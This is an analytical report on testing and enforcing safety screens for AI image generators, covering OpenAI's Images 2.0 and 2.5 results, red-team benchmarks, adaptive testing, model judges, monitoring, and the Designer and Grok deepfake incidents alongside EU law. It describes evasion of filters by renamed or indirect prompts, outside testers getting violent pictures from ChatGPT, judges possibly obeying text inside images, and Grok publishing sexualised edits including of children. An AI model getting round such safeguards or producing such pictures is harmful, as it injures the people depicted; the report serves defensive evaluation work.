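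OpenAI doesn't break down the 27 and 58 missed pictures by subject, so the misses could be scattered across subjects or could come mostly from one that the checks handle poorly. Those two problems would need very different repairs. In the company's later results for Images 2.5, which are broken down by subject, the share of unsafe pictures that got through varied.

### Why recall fell in thinking mode

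Both checks had lower recall in thinking mode, but the share of safe outcomes stayed at about 99%. The table converts OpenAI's counts into violating pictures per 1,000 generated so that the two modes can be compared.

| Who caught the violating picture | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 150.7 | 24.9 | −83% |
| Image check only | 41.5 | 26.5 | −36% |
| Prompt layer only | 19.3 | 7.1 | −63% |
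| Neither | 8.7 | 8.4 | −4% |

Most of the violating pictures that safe completion prevented were ones that both checks would have caught. Recall is a share of the violating pictures that remain, so it falls when the easy ones go, even if neither check would change its verdict on any picture. The share of all pictures that are violating and undetected is

violation rate × (1 − recall),

which is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%, in instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%, in thinking mode.

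The last row rests on so few pictures that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 50%. OpenAI also ran the same prompts through thinking mode more than once to collect enough violations. Some of the 464 pictures therefore probably share a prompt, which makes them less informative than 464 pictures from different prompts would be.

Safe completion and the prompt layer seem to stop largely the same violations. The number of violating pictures fell by 81% for prompts the layer would have flagged, but by only 30% for prompts it would have passed. This makes sense because a model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can look for a safe version, and different language models often miss the same harmful requests.

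*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) shows a similar contrast between two companies' image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On T2ISafety, a public test of image safety, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. According to the report, Nano Banana Pro tended to soften requests, whereas Seedream tended either to block them or to let them through, and its failures were often highly toxic or disturbing. Recall counts every missed picture equally, however severe the violation, so a provider comparing these two designs should also grade how bad the missed pictures are. OpenAI reports no such grades for the pictures its checks missed.

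### Which second check to add

A candidate check's overall recall is a poor guide to how much it would add to an existing check. Suppose the existing check misses 100 of 1,000 violating pictures. One candidate catches 90% of all 1,000 but only 20 of the 100 missed pictures, because its weaknesses are similar to the existing check's. Another catches only 60% overall but 60 of the missed pictures, so it is the better addition despite its lower recall.

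A provider with only a prompt screen should therefore add an image check before it buys a better prompt screen. If it already has both, and its generator turns harmful requests into safe ones, another model that reads prompts will probably repeat work the system already does. In the thinking-mode results, all 58 remaining misses were pictures from harmless-looking prompts, which suggests improving the image check on such pictures.

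Each added check also causes wrongful refusals, which OpenAI's test can't measure. The test's figure for safe outcomes counts every harmless picture as a success, even if a check would have blocked it. In instant mode the grader found no violation in 2,427 pictures, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of these the prompt layer flagged.

Suppose a prompt layer raises recall by 8.8 percentage points, as in instant mode, but also wrongly refuses another 0.5% of permitted requests. In a service where 0.5% of requests violate the policy, it would stop 44 more violations in every 100,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 500 more permitted ones. The layer is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which is easily true of a sexual deepfake but not of a stray logo.

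For mild rules, the provider could block a picture only when both checks flag it. This would cause fewer wrongful refusals, but it would have caught 469 of the 685 violating pictures in instant mode (68%) and 173 of the 464 in thinking mode (37%).

Combining the prompt and image scores preserves more information than combining two yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 0.5% of requests are violations and a certain prompt score is 20 times as common among violating requests as among permitted ones. That score raises the probability of a violation to only about 9%. If the image's score is also 20 times as common among violations, and the two scores are independent within each group, the probability rises to about 67%. At a threshold of 50%, neither score alone would justify a block, but the two together would. To combine the scores, the system must keep the prompt's score and pass it to the image check.

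### When one model does both jobs

The reasoning model in Images 2.0 may make the same mistake about a request and its picture, which limits how low the share of violations missed by both checks can go. If 2% of violating pictures depend on a symbol that the model doesn't know, at least 2% will pass both checks, however much the provider improves the checks in other ways.

The near-independence in OpenAI's results doesn't settle how serious this problem is. The system card attributes the image check's catches to the reasoning model but doesn't identify the "prompt-layer safety model". If that model was one of the separate upstream classifiers, the results show that two different models made different mistakes and provide no evidence about one model that does both jobs.

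The automated grader could share a weakness with the image check too. If both miss a violation, the picture never enters the 685, so the image check's recall looks better than it is. The grader can also label a harmless picture a violation, which counts the image check's correct verdict as a miss. Having people label a random sample of the pictures, including ones that the grader passed, would reveal both kinds of mistake.

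A provider can reduce the weaknesses its checks share by using models with different training or by checking the content in a different form. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, which covers a video generator, describes both approaches. OpenAI runs classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model on the finished video, and it also runs safety models on written descriptions of the scenes. A text model may detect a meaning in the description that an image classifier misses, but it can't detect a detail that the description omits.

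A provider can't tell from its everyday logs how far the two checks overlap, because a refused prompt produces no picture for the image check to assess. It has to run a separate test in which the generator draws the picture even when the prompt screen rejects the prompt, and record both results. It can't do this for child sexual abuse material, since making the pictures would be a crime in many countries. For that category, the provider has to test the prompt screen on text alone and the image check on material it may lawfully use.

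## Testing the screen against people who adapt

A test of how a prompt screen handles people who try again after a refusal must let testers make repeated attempts and must check the picture, if any, that each attempt produces. It must also include requests that the developers never used to tune the screen.

### What to count

For every attempt, the tester should record the screen's verdict, the image check's verdict, whether a picture reached the user and whether that picture breaks the policy. The most serious failure is a violating picture that reaches the user. The tester should also record when a forbidden request passes the screen but yields a harmless picture, because a better generator may draw what the request describes.

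*FVH-Bench* tests eleven generators on pictures that look harmless but serve a harmful purpose. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests (5.38%) and Wan 2.7 Image the fewest (0.45%). Yet 94.6% of GPT Image 2's pictures scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they realised the harmful purpose, compared with 16.6% of Wan's. Wan also followed its prompts less closely, scoring 3.73 out of 5 to GPT Image 2's 4.64, which is probably why its pictures were less harmful. A tester who looked only at the pictures would rate Wan as the safer system, even though a better generator behind the same screen would remove that advantage.

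The tester should send requests by the same route as a user, with the chat model, any rewriting and both checks switched on. Testing the screener alone helps developers find the part that needs repair, but they can't work out from its miss rate how many forbidden pictures users will receive. Technical errors need their own category, as in *FVH-Bench*, so that requests that fail because of a server fault aren't counted as blocked by the screen.

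### Writing the requests

The violating set needs several requests for each rule, some direct and some indirect, each with a description of the picture that would count as a failure. The allowed set needs a similar but permitted request for each of them. For the rule on deceptive pictures of real people, the violating set could include a request for a realistic photo of a named mayor under arrest, and the allowed set could include a request for the same scene with the word "fake" across it. Over-refusal datasets such as OVERT can supply some of the allowed requests, and a random sample of ordinary user requests should supply the rest.

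Labelling takes a lot of work. For *FVH-Bench*, a group of AI agents running on GPT-5.4 drafted 750 requests, and automated review removed or revised the weak ones. Five people then independently checked each remaining request for a clear harmful objective, the right category and consistent wording. The final set has 669 requests, each approved by at least four reviewers.

A service that accepts twenty languages needs separate test results for each, since a good average can hide one language in which the screener misses nearly everything. Translating test prompts alone won't cover scenes whose harmful meaning is local, like those in CuRSE-Bench.

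### The same forbidden picture, requested in different ways

Users can also ask for a picture by typing a description, uploading a photo to edit, combining several photos or making a series of changes. To compare these methods fairly, the tester has to keep the forbidden result the same and change only the form of the request.

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this for models that both read and produce text and pictures. They described 781 forbidden pictures and turned each description into four test cases, one for each route. They also described 1,226 forbidden text answers and made three cases from each, bringing the total to 6,802 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the writing, and human experts filtered the results. The table shows how often two commercial systems produced harmful output, averaged so that every category of harm counts equally.

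| Type of request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a description | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of an uploaded picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Several pictures combined | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edits over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text answers (three types of task) | 5.5–12.7% | 26.5–36.4% |

A developer who tested GPT-5 only with typed descriptions would have underestimated its failure rate on combined pictures by about eight percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the newer kinds of task are riskier for commercial systems. This was true of GPT-5, but Gemini did about equally well on combined pictures and typed descriptions.

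Both systems failed more often when the output was a picture than when it was text. The picture and text cases cover different harms, which may explain some of the gap.

Some of the thirteen open models had lower failure rates than GPT-5 on combined pictures. OmniGen2, for example, produced harmful output in 26.1% of cases. Lee and colleagues note that open models generally draw whatever the user asks for, so the low rate may mean that OmniGen2 is bad at combining pictures.

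Lee and colleagues also separated two kinds of refusal. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model writes that it won't help. For image generation, both commercial systems refused only at the system level. For text, GPT-5's refusals came mostly from the model and Gemini's mostly from the system. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters around image generation may explain why refusals differ between images and text.

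Knowing whether the chat model or a filter refused a request helps a developer decide what to repair. If the chat model never declines requests for forbidden pictures, the filters have to catch them all, and better training of the chat model might add a second layer of protection. A provider can record the source of each refusal in its own logs.

### What OpenAI measured for Images 2.5

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 as a whole system, using prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. It ran the same prompts through the two versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, and through Images 2.0 for comparison. The table gives the share of prompts for which an unsafe picture got past every check.

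| Subject | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing, violent and nonviolent | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, including the fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. The rise described earlier in the share of prompts that ended in a safe picture was significant for both Sunburst and Flare, so the evidence that the new system draws more safe pictures is stronger than the evidence that it lets fewer unsafe ones through.

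OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used. If it used 3,112, as it did for the Images 2.0 system card, the overall percentages fit 34 unsafe pictures for Sunburst and 51 for Images 2.0. On those counts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.8% to 1.5% for Sunburst and 1.2% to 2.2% for Images 2.0. OpenAI would have needed about 7,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

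The results for individual subjects are based on far fewer prompts. The figures for sexual prompts are consistent with four failures out of 193 for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. Those for extremism are consistent with 39 prompts, with one failure for the old system and none for the new ones. Even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 8%.

The counts also suggest that the two systems failed on different prompts. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which ignores prompts on which both systems failed or both succeeded, and checks whether one system failed on more of the remaining prompts than chance would explain. Images 2.0 had 17 more failures than Sunburst. The more failures the systems shared, the stronger the evidence from that difference would be, because fewer prompts would remain. Ten or more shared failures would have made the result significant, which it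 was not. If the counts are right, the systems therefore shared at most nine failures, and at least 25 of Sunburst's 34 failures were on prompts that Images 2.0 had handled safely. Either the new system gained new weaknesses while losing old ones, or many of these failures depend on chance and would change if OpenAI ran the same test again.

OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to "a fixed adversarial test set" and to the configurations it tested. The findings therefore may not hold for Images 2.6, and they don't measure how often a person would succeed after seeing why earlier requests failed.

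### Why the two system cards don't compare

The Images 2.5 card gives a failure rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the Images 2.0 card gives different figures. In that card, OpenAI reported that both checks missed 3.9% of the violating pictures in instant mode, or 0.87% of all the pictures generated.

Neither figure is comparable with Sunburst's 1.09%. The 3.9% leaves out every prompt that produced a harmless picture, while the 1.09% includes them all. The two comparisons also lead to opposite conclusions, with the new system looking more than three times as safe next to 3.9% but slightly worse next to 0.87%.

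The 0.87% has a more suitable denominator, but OpenAI obtained it differently. In April it looked at finished pictures and worked out which ones each check would have caught. In September it sorted prompts by their outcome, counting a prompt as blocked if the safeguards stopped it and no picture appeared. Some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The newer card also doesn't say which mode of Images 2.0 served as the baseline, whether the grader was the same, or whether the old product's safeguards had changed since April. The only fair comparison is within the Images 2.5 card, where OpenAI tested all three systems on the same prompts with the same grading.

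### Fifty attempts

A failure rate of 1.09% sounds low, but it applies to a single attempt. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one unsafe picture in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0109)^*n*,

which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 42% for 50 and 67% for 100. The uncertainty in the rate carries over. With the confidence interval above, the figure for 50 attempts could be anywhere from about a third to just over a half.

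As noted earlier, real attempts are not independent. Repeating one prompt is less effective than the formula implies, because prompts differ. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that prompt *i* succeeds on one attempt. If a person picks a prompt at random and sends it *n* times, the chance of success is

1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*,

which can equal the earlier figure but never exceed it. At one extreme, every prompt has a 1.09% chance, and 100 attempts succeed 67% of the time. At the other, 1.09% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so sending the same prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. A provider can find out where its own system lies by running each test prompt ten or twenty times. OpenAI did rerun its prompts for the thinking mode of Images 2.0, but it published only the combined total.

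People who learn from refusals and share what works can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The chance of success also depends on the subject. At Sunburst's rates, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 23% of the time for sexual prompts and 77% of the time for prompts about wrongdoing.

A limit on requests slows repeated attempts but doesn't change the chance that any one of them succeeds. If each account gets ten pictures a day, fifty attempts take five days, or one day for somebody with five accounts. The delay may be enough to discourage casual misuse, and it gives the provider time to notice a pattern.

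A limit on blocked requests works differently. Let *b* be the chance that the system blocks an attempt and *u* the chance that it shows an unsafe picture. If the provider suspends an account after five blocks, the chance that the user gets an unsafe picture first is

1 − (*b* / (*b* + *u*))⁵,

however many attempts the user makes. This again treats attempts as independent. Attempts that end in a safe picture drop out of the formula because they bring the user no closer to either result. The table applies it to OpenAI's figures for Sunburst.

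| Subject | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture before the fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 21.9% | 1.09% | 22% |
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 3% |
| Wrongdoing, violent and nonviolent | 10.2% | 2.86% | 71% |

The limit works well against sexual prompts because nearly every attempt counts towards suspension. It does little against prompts about wrongdoing, because the system usually responds with a safe picture and the user can keep trying. A provider whose system often turns forbidden requests into safe pictures should therefore record the prompt screen's verdict and count the attempt, even if the screen blocks nothing.

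A limit on refusals per user also affects people who did nothing wrong. If the filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of permitted requests, an illustrator would reach five refusals after about 1,000 such requests, so the provider should count only recent refusals.

### Letting testers adapt

In adaptive testing, the tester knows something about the defence and changes tactics in response. The provider gives each tester the policy, a set of forbidden pictures to try to generate, and a budget of attempts. It then reports the share of those pictures that testers generated within 1, 10 and 50 attempts. A screen with a share of 2% at all three points is much stronger than one whose share rises from 1% to 40%, though a test with one attempt per prompt would rank the second screen higher.

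Two groups of testers are better than one. The first should see only what users see, including the real error messages, so that its results resemble misuse by outsiders. The second should know the screener, its instructions and its thresholds. Its success rate gives a more pessimistic estimate of how well the screen holds up, which is useful because those details can leak. SafeGuider's adaptive test was of the second kind, but it used an automated search instead of people.

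Researchers have repeatedly evaded commercial prompt filters, including those based on large language models, in studies published from 2023 to 2026. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports another case from October 2026. Defences that did well on fixed tests have often failed when attackers adapted to them.

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security company, reported that it could get violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT. OpenAI added safeguards, but the testers then said they had found other ways through, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). These are the claims of a company that specialises in finding such weaknesses, and they come without success rates. Still, if testing had stopped once OpenAI repaired the reported weakness, the repair would have looked successful.

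OpenAI's tests of its text models come closer to this. Its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has one section on attempts to get round the safeguards over several turns and another on mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users. The Images 2.5 card reports no equivalent for pictures.

### Keeping a fresh set

When testers find a weakness, the developers will want to add the requests that got past the screen to their test set and repair the screen until it catches them. This is sensible because they can then check whether a later change brings the weakness back. But the screen's results on those requests are no longer good evidence of how well it will catch new ones.

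The provider therefore needs a second set of test requests that the developers never see. Other people should write it, preferably after the repair and without studying the old failures, and the provider should run it only before major decisions. If 1% of the old forbidden requests succeed and 6% of the fresh ones do, the 6% is the better estimate of how the screen will handle new requests. Every decision based on the fresh set's results tunes the system to it a little, so the estimate becomes less reliable after a few uses.

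OpenAI may have used the same prompts for Images 2.5 as for Images 2.0, since the numbers are consistent with this. If so, it had more than four months between the two cards to fix known failures. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the September prompts were new.

### Harm that isn't visible at a glance

A test set of nudity, gore and hate symbols doesn't test whether the system recognises a forged record or a diagram for a dangerous procedure. *FVH-Bench* covers this gap by testing for five harmful functions: guiding a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, imitating a digital interface, borrowing the authority of an institution, and promoting something harmful. One of its examples is a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication.

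The researchers also tested whether safety detectors could recognise such pictures after generation. They used 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types, such as diagrams and records.

| Detector | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
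| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures about equally often, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart in this test. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful pictures when it could also read the prompt. This is further evidence that a prompt can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from the picture alone.

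The last two rows use the same language model with different instructions. With the general policy, GPT-5.4 made a single judgment across ten areas of risk. In the other version, the system checked three conditions for each harmful function: whether the relevant content was present, whether it was substantially harmful, and whether its presentation supported the harm. It also checked for context that neutralised the harm. Splitting the judgment this way raised recall by 28 percentage points and needed an average of only 1.57 model calls per picture. A developer who turns a broad rule into narrow questions, as with the fake-arrest rule, may see a similar benefit.

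The 90.8% is probably higher than a provider would get on other material, because the researchers designed the conditions around the same five functions that define harm in their test, and GPT-5.4 also powered the agents that wrote the prompts. There were no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, but the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would be far too high for a service where violations are rare.

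### When a model is the judge

People can't label every picture in a test with thousands of attempts, so OpenAI, Lee and colleagues and the *FVH-Bench* researchers all used AI models as judges. When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can distort the result. Let *π* be the true share of unsafe pictures, *s* the share of unsafe pictures that the judge recognises and *f* the share of safe pictures that it wrongly calls unsafe. The measured rate is

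*m* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*.

With *π* = 1%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the measured rate is 1.89%, and more than half of the reported failures are mistakes by the judge. If a better screen halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 1.45%. Errors at this level could easily hide a difference as small as the one between Images 2.0 and Images 2.5.

If people label a random sample of the judge's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, the provider can estimate *s* and *f* and correct the result:

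*π* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The sample of "safe" verdicts has to be large, because an error of half a percentage point in *f* matters when *π* is only 1%. It is often simpler to have people check every picture the judge labels unsafe, which removes the false alarms, and then sample the rest for missed violations.

Published checks show that model judges and people rank pictures in a similar order, but not that they agree on where a violation begins. Lee and colleagues averaged the ratings of three models and found a correlation of 0.962 with the average of three people. In *FVH-Bench*, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.94, based on 300 pictures. A judge that rated every picture exactly half a point higher than people did would have a perfect correlation and still put many pictures on the wrong side of a cut-off.

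The choice of pictures can also raise the correlation. For *FVH-Bench*, researchers deliberately picked pictures from across the range of scores. People agree more easily on the order of very different pictures than of similar ones, and the researchers say the result may not apply to the usual mix of pictures.

Using several judges reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but models can share blind spots. Blind spots can also remain when one model is asked ten times, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, because repetition mainly removes random variation. In *UniSAFE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the test cases, answered the text tasks and was one of the judges. Another judge, GPT-5-nano, was made by OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5. The judges' agreement with human ratings makes serious favouritism less likely, but a provider testing its own system should include a judge from another company.

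Systems are also poor at assessing the safety of their own outputs. When Lee and colleagues asked models whether their own outputs were unsafe, the leading ones agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time. GPT-5 produced the fewest harmful outputs but also scored low on this measure.

Finally, a judge may refuse to assess a picture or may follow instructions written inside it. The *FVH-Bench* instructions tell the judges to treat any text in the picture as material to assess, and to return no score if they can't open or assess the picture. A provider should give its judge the same instructions and send any unscored pictures to a person. If the software records a missing verdict as "safe", pictures too disturbing for the judge to assess will improve the system's score.

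## Running the screen after release

Users send requests that no test set contains. After release, the provider has to find the screen's failures in live traffic, fix them, and deal with people who cause them on purpose.

### Online and offline monitoring

Online monitoring runs while the user waits and can block an image. Offline monitoring runs later on stored conversations, so it can't block anything, but it can spend minutes on one case and compare requests made days apart.

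OpenAI reports that it has expanded both kinds for its image products and runs several sets of tests for higher-risk categories involving minors. It describes offline review in detail only for biological misuse. Reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology work alongside human reviewers to search conversations for misuse, drawing partly on the image monitor's analysis. OpenAI suspends some accounts when the misuse continues. It doesn't say whether it reviews conversations about other subjects, such as political deepfakes, in the same way.

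To review requests offline, the provider needs to record each request's wording, any uploaded image, the final prompt, every check's score and verdict, and what the user received. It also needs to record the versions of the policy, screener and generator, or nobody can work out which change caused a failure. These logs contain intimate and medical material, so the provider should limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.

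Random sampling finds common errors, such as wrongful refusals, but usually misses rare ones. Suppose a new weakness lets through one forbidden image in a million. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, that is 4,000 forbidden images. Reviewers who checked 70,000 random images a week would have only a 7% chance of seeing one. To find rare failures, they need leads, such as accounts with several blocked requests, complaints from the people depicted, and images that turn up elsewhere.

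A provider can investigate a picture found elsewhere only if it can tell that its own system made the picture. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to its images. With Images 2.5, it also adopted SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, for images from ChatGPT and its API. The watermark is meant to be harder to lose than the metadata, which a screenshot removes.

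### From repeated blocks to a suspended account

One block is weak evidence against a user, but several blocks close together are much stronger evidence. Suppose the system blocks 22% of requests from people who persistently seek forbidden pictures, about the rate for OpenAI's adversarial prompts, and 0.5% of requests from everyone else. If the blocks are independent, the chance of at least three blocks in 20 requests is about 85% for a user in the first group and about 1 in 7,500 for a user in the second.

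Most of the accounts this rule flags could still be innocent. If 1,000 of 10 million accounts belong to persistent offenders, the rule would flag about 850 of those and 1,340 others. In practice, wrongful refusals also cluster among users such as crime illustrators. The provider should therefore use the rule to choose accounts for human review, not to suspend them automatically. While a review is pending, the provider can slow the account down or switch off edits to photographs of people.

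### Repairing a failure without causing another

When a harmful picture gets through, the repair depends on the cause. If the policy allows the picture, the company has to change the policy. If the policy forbids the picture but is worded unclearly, someone has to rewrite the rule. If the rule is clear and the screener still misjudges the request, the screener needs new examples or a replacement. Sometimes the check never ran, perhaps because a new editing feature sends requests to the generator by a route that bypasses the screener.

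Before switching to a repaired screener, the provider can run it alongside the old one on live requests without applying its decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 2,000 of a million requests. Reviewers only need to label those 2,000 to learn whether the new version makes fewer mistakes, since the two versions are right or wrong together on the others. If the new version is right in 1,200 cases and the old one in 800, the change removes a net 400 mistakes. It may still be a bad change if the 800 new mistakes include letting through sexual deepfakes and the 1,200 corrected ones mostly involve brand logos.

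The provider should also rerun its old tests, including every past failure, and release the new version to a small share of users first. It should do the same when the generator changes, even if the screener stays the same.

### How much a refusal should explain

A medical illustrator who sees only "request blocked" can't tell whether to reword the prompt, upload a different photo or give up. The provider can help by naming the broad rule and suggesting a permitted alternative: "We don't make realistic nude pictures of identifiable people. You can ask for an anatomical drawing of an invented person, or request a review."

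Telling users which published rule their request broke reveals little, but telling them which stage of the screening blocked it, as OpenAI's API can, helps people who are probing the system. This hardly matters for a rule about logos, but providers should not disclose the stage when they block sexual deepfakes.

Users also need a way to challenge mistakes. A person who took no part in the original decision should review an account suspension. Refusals of single requests are too numerous for human review, so a slower and more capable model could reconsider them. But every automated appeal gives a violating request another chance to pass. In the earlier example of a million requests, the screen stopped 4,750 violating requests and missed 250. If users appealed all 4,750 refusals and the second model wrongly approved 5% of them, about 240 more violating requests would get through, nearly doubling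 the misses. The provider should limit how often an account can appeal and exclude the most harmful categories from automated appeals.

Successful appeals give developers examples of wrongful refusals. Developers can't tell from them how common such refusals are, because many users try again or leave instead of appealing.

### Microsoft Designer, January 2024

In January 2024, fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The news site 404 Media traced them to an online group whose members recommended Designer, a free Microsoft tool that used DALL·E 3. Microsoft's rules already banned sexual content and intimate pictures made without consent, so the failure was in enforcing the rules.

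404 Media reported that the tool blocked some famous names but that group members got around this by altering the names or describing the people indirectly. Word lists usually miss both, but that doesn't explain why the image check let the pictures through, since sexual content is generally visible in the image.

Microsoft disputed part of this account. It said that its explicit-content filters had been running, that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing them, and that it could not reproduce the pictures. It still strengthened its prompt filtering. Without the logs, outsiders couldn't tell whether the image check had failed, had classified the pictures as acceptable, or had never run on some of them because they came from another tool.

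A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, then wrote to US lawmakers and to the attorney general of Washington state. Jones said he had found a weakness in DALL·E 3's safeguards in December 2023 and had reported it to Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the technique he had shared did not bypass its safety systems. That dispute was also not publicly resolved.

US legislation has since concentrated on distribution. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publishing intimate pictures, real or generated, without consent. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored* that platforms in the US and the UK now have to remove AI-generated intimate pictures within 48 hours. This deadline limits how far a picture spreads but doesn't require the generator to block it.

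### Grok, January 2026

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, and some showed children. The same system generated and published the pictures, so any that its checks missed became public without further review.

Many of these users stated openly what they wanted, so their success suggests a missing check or permissive rules more than clever disguise. The missing check and the permissive rules probably both contributed. xAI had chosen to allow more sexual content than its competitors and had offered a "spicy" mode in 2025, so some revealing edits of adults may have been within its rules. Sexualised pictures of children were against the rules, so those were a failure of the safeguards. xAI has not published enough about its checks to establish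 which one failed.

X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the requests and made them easier to identify, but it didn't change which images Grok would generate for subscribers.

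On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, and location-based blocks where such pictures are illegal. The first measure both tightened the rule and added enforcement. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok, they still got sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, including some in which they had said the subject did not consent. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused similar requests, so a stricter screen was feasible.

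Ofcom, the UK regulator for online safety, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It was still publishing updates in October (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). The European Commission opened proceedings against X in late January. Data protection authorities from 61 jurisdictions issued a joint warning about realistic pictures of identifiable people made without consent, according to Digital Watch's *EDPS and regulators unite to address misuse of AI imagery across jurisdictions*.

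### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

*European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, an AFP report in Khaleej Times, describes a change in European law that followed the outrage over Grok. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and its scope includes general image generators.

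The ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. For adults, the definitions lead to these results:

| Picture made without the person's consent | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a colleague | Yes |
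| Realistic nude of the same colleague standing on the Moon | Yes, because only the depiction of the person has to be realistic |
| The colleague in a bikini, with no intimate parts visible | No |
| A cartoonish or physically impossible body | No |
| A nude of an invented person who resembles nobody identifiable | No |
| An existing nude photograph with more brightness or a new background | No |

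Many of the bikini edits that caused the outrage over Grok would fall outside this ban (third row). Other laws may still cover them, and a provider can forbid them in its own policy.

A company that sells a system in the EU breaks the ban in either of two situations. In one, making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudification app. The other can apply to a general generator, and it has two conditions, both of which must hold:

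1. The system's design or abilities make the forbidden result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Many capable generators probably meet the first condition, because they can draw realistic people and users predictably ask for nudes. Their legality then depends on the safeguards.

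The law doesn't specifically require a prompt screen. Its introductory text, which guides interpretation, lists measures providers could use, including filtered training data, refusal training, prompt checks while the system runs, classifiers, usage limits, abuse detection, and a way to report pictures. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material, taking foreseeable evasion into account.

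The law sets no minimum recall or maximum failure rate. "Reliably prevent" in the binding article sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce" in the introduction, and regulators or courts will have to decide how much failure is tolerable. The standard will also rise as competitors' safeguards improve. To show that its measures work, a provider needs test results for this particular harm. OpenAI's published results for Images 2.5 don't supply them, because they have one category for sexual pictures and another that combines compromising depictions of real people with other content, including religious satire.

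Because providers have a duty to correct misuse, the legal test also covers what they do after release. A provider with a good screen at launch could still break the ban if it ignored reports that people had found a way around the screen. The duty depends partly on how the model is released, so a provider may have to do less to correct misuse of a downloadable model than of a hosted service.

The ban applies to organisations that use such a system only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material, so generating a nude by accident doesn't breach it. The AI Act also exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, though criminal law may still apply to them. A developer who sells an app built on OpenAI's API may count as a provider and can't assume that OpenAI's filters satisfy the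 law for both companies.

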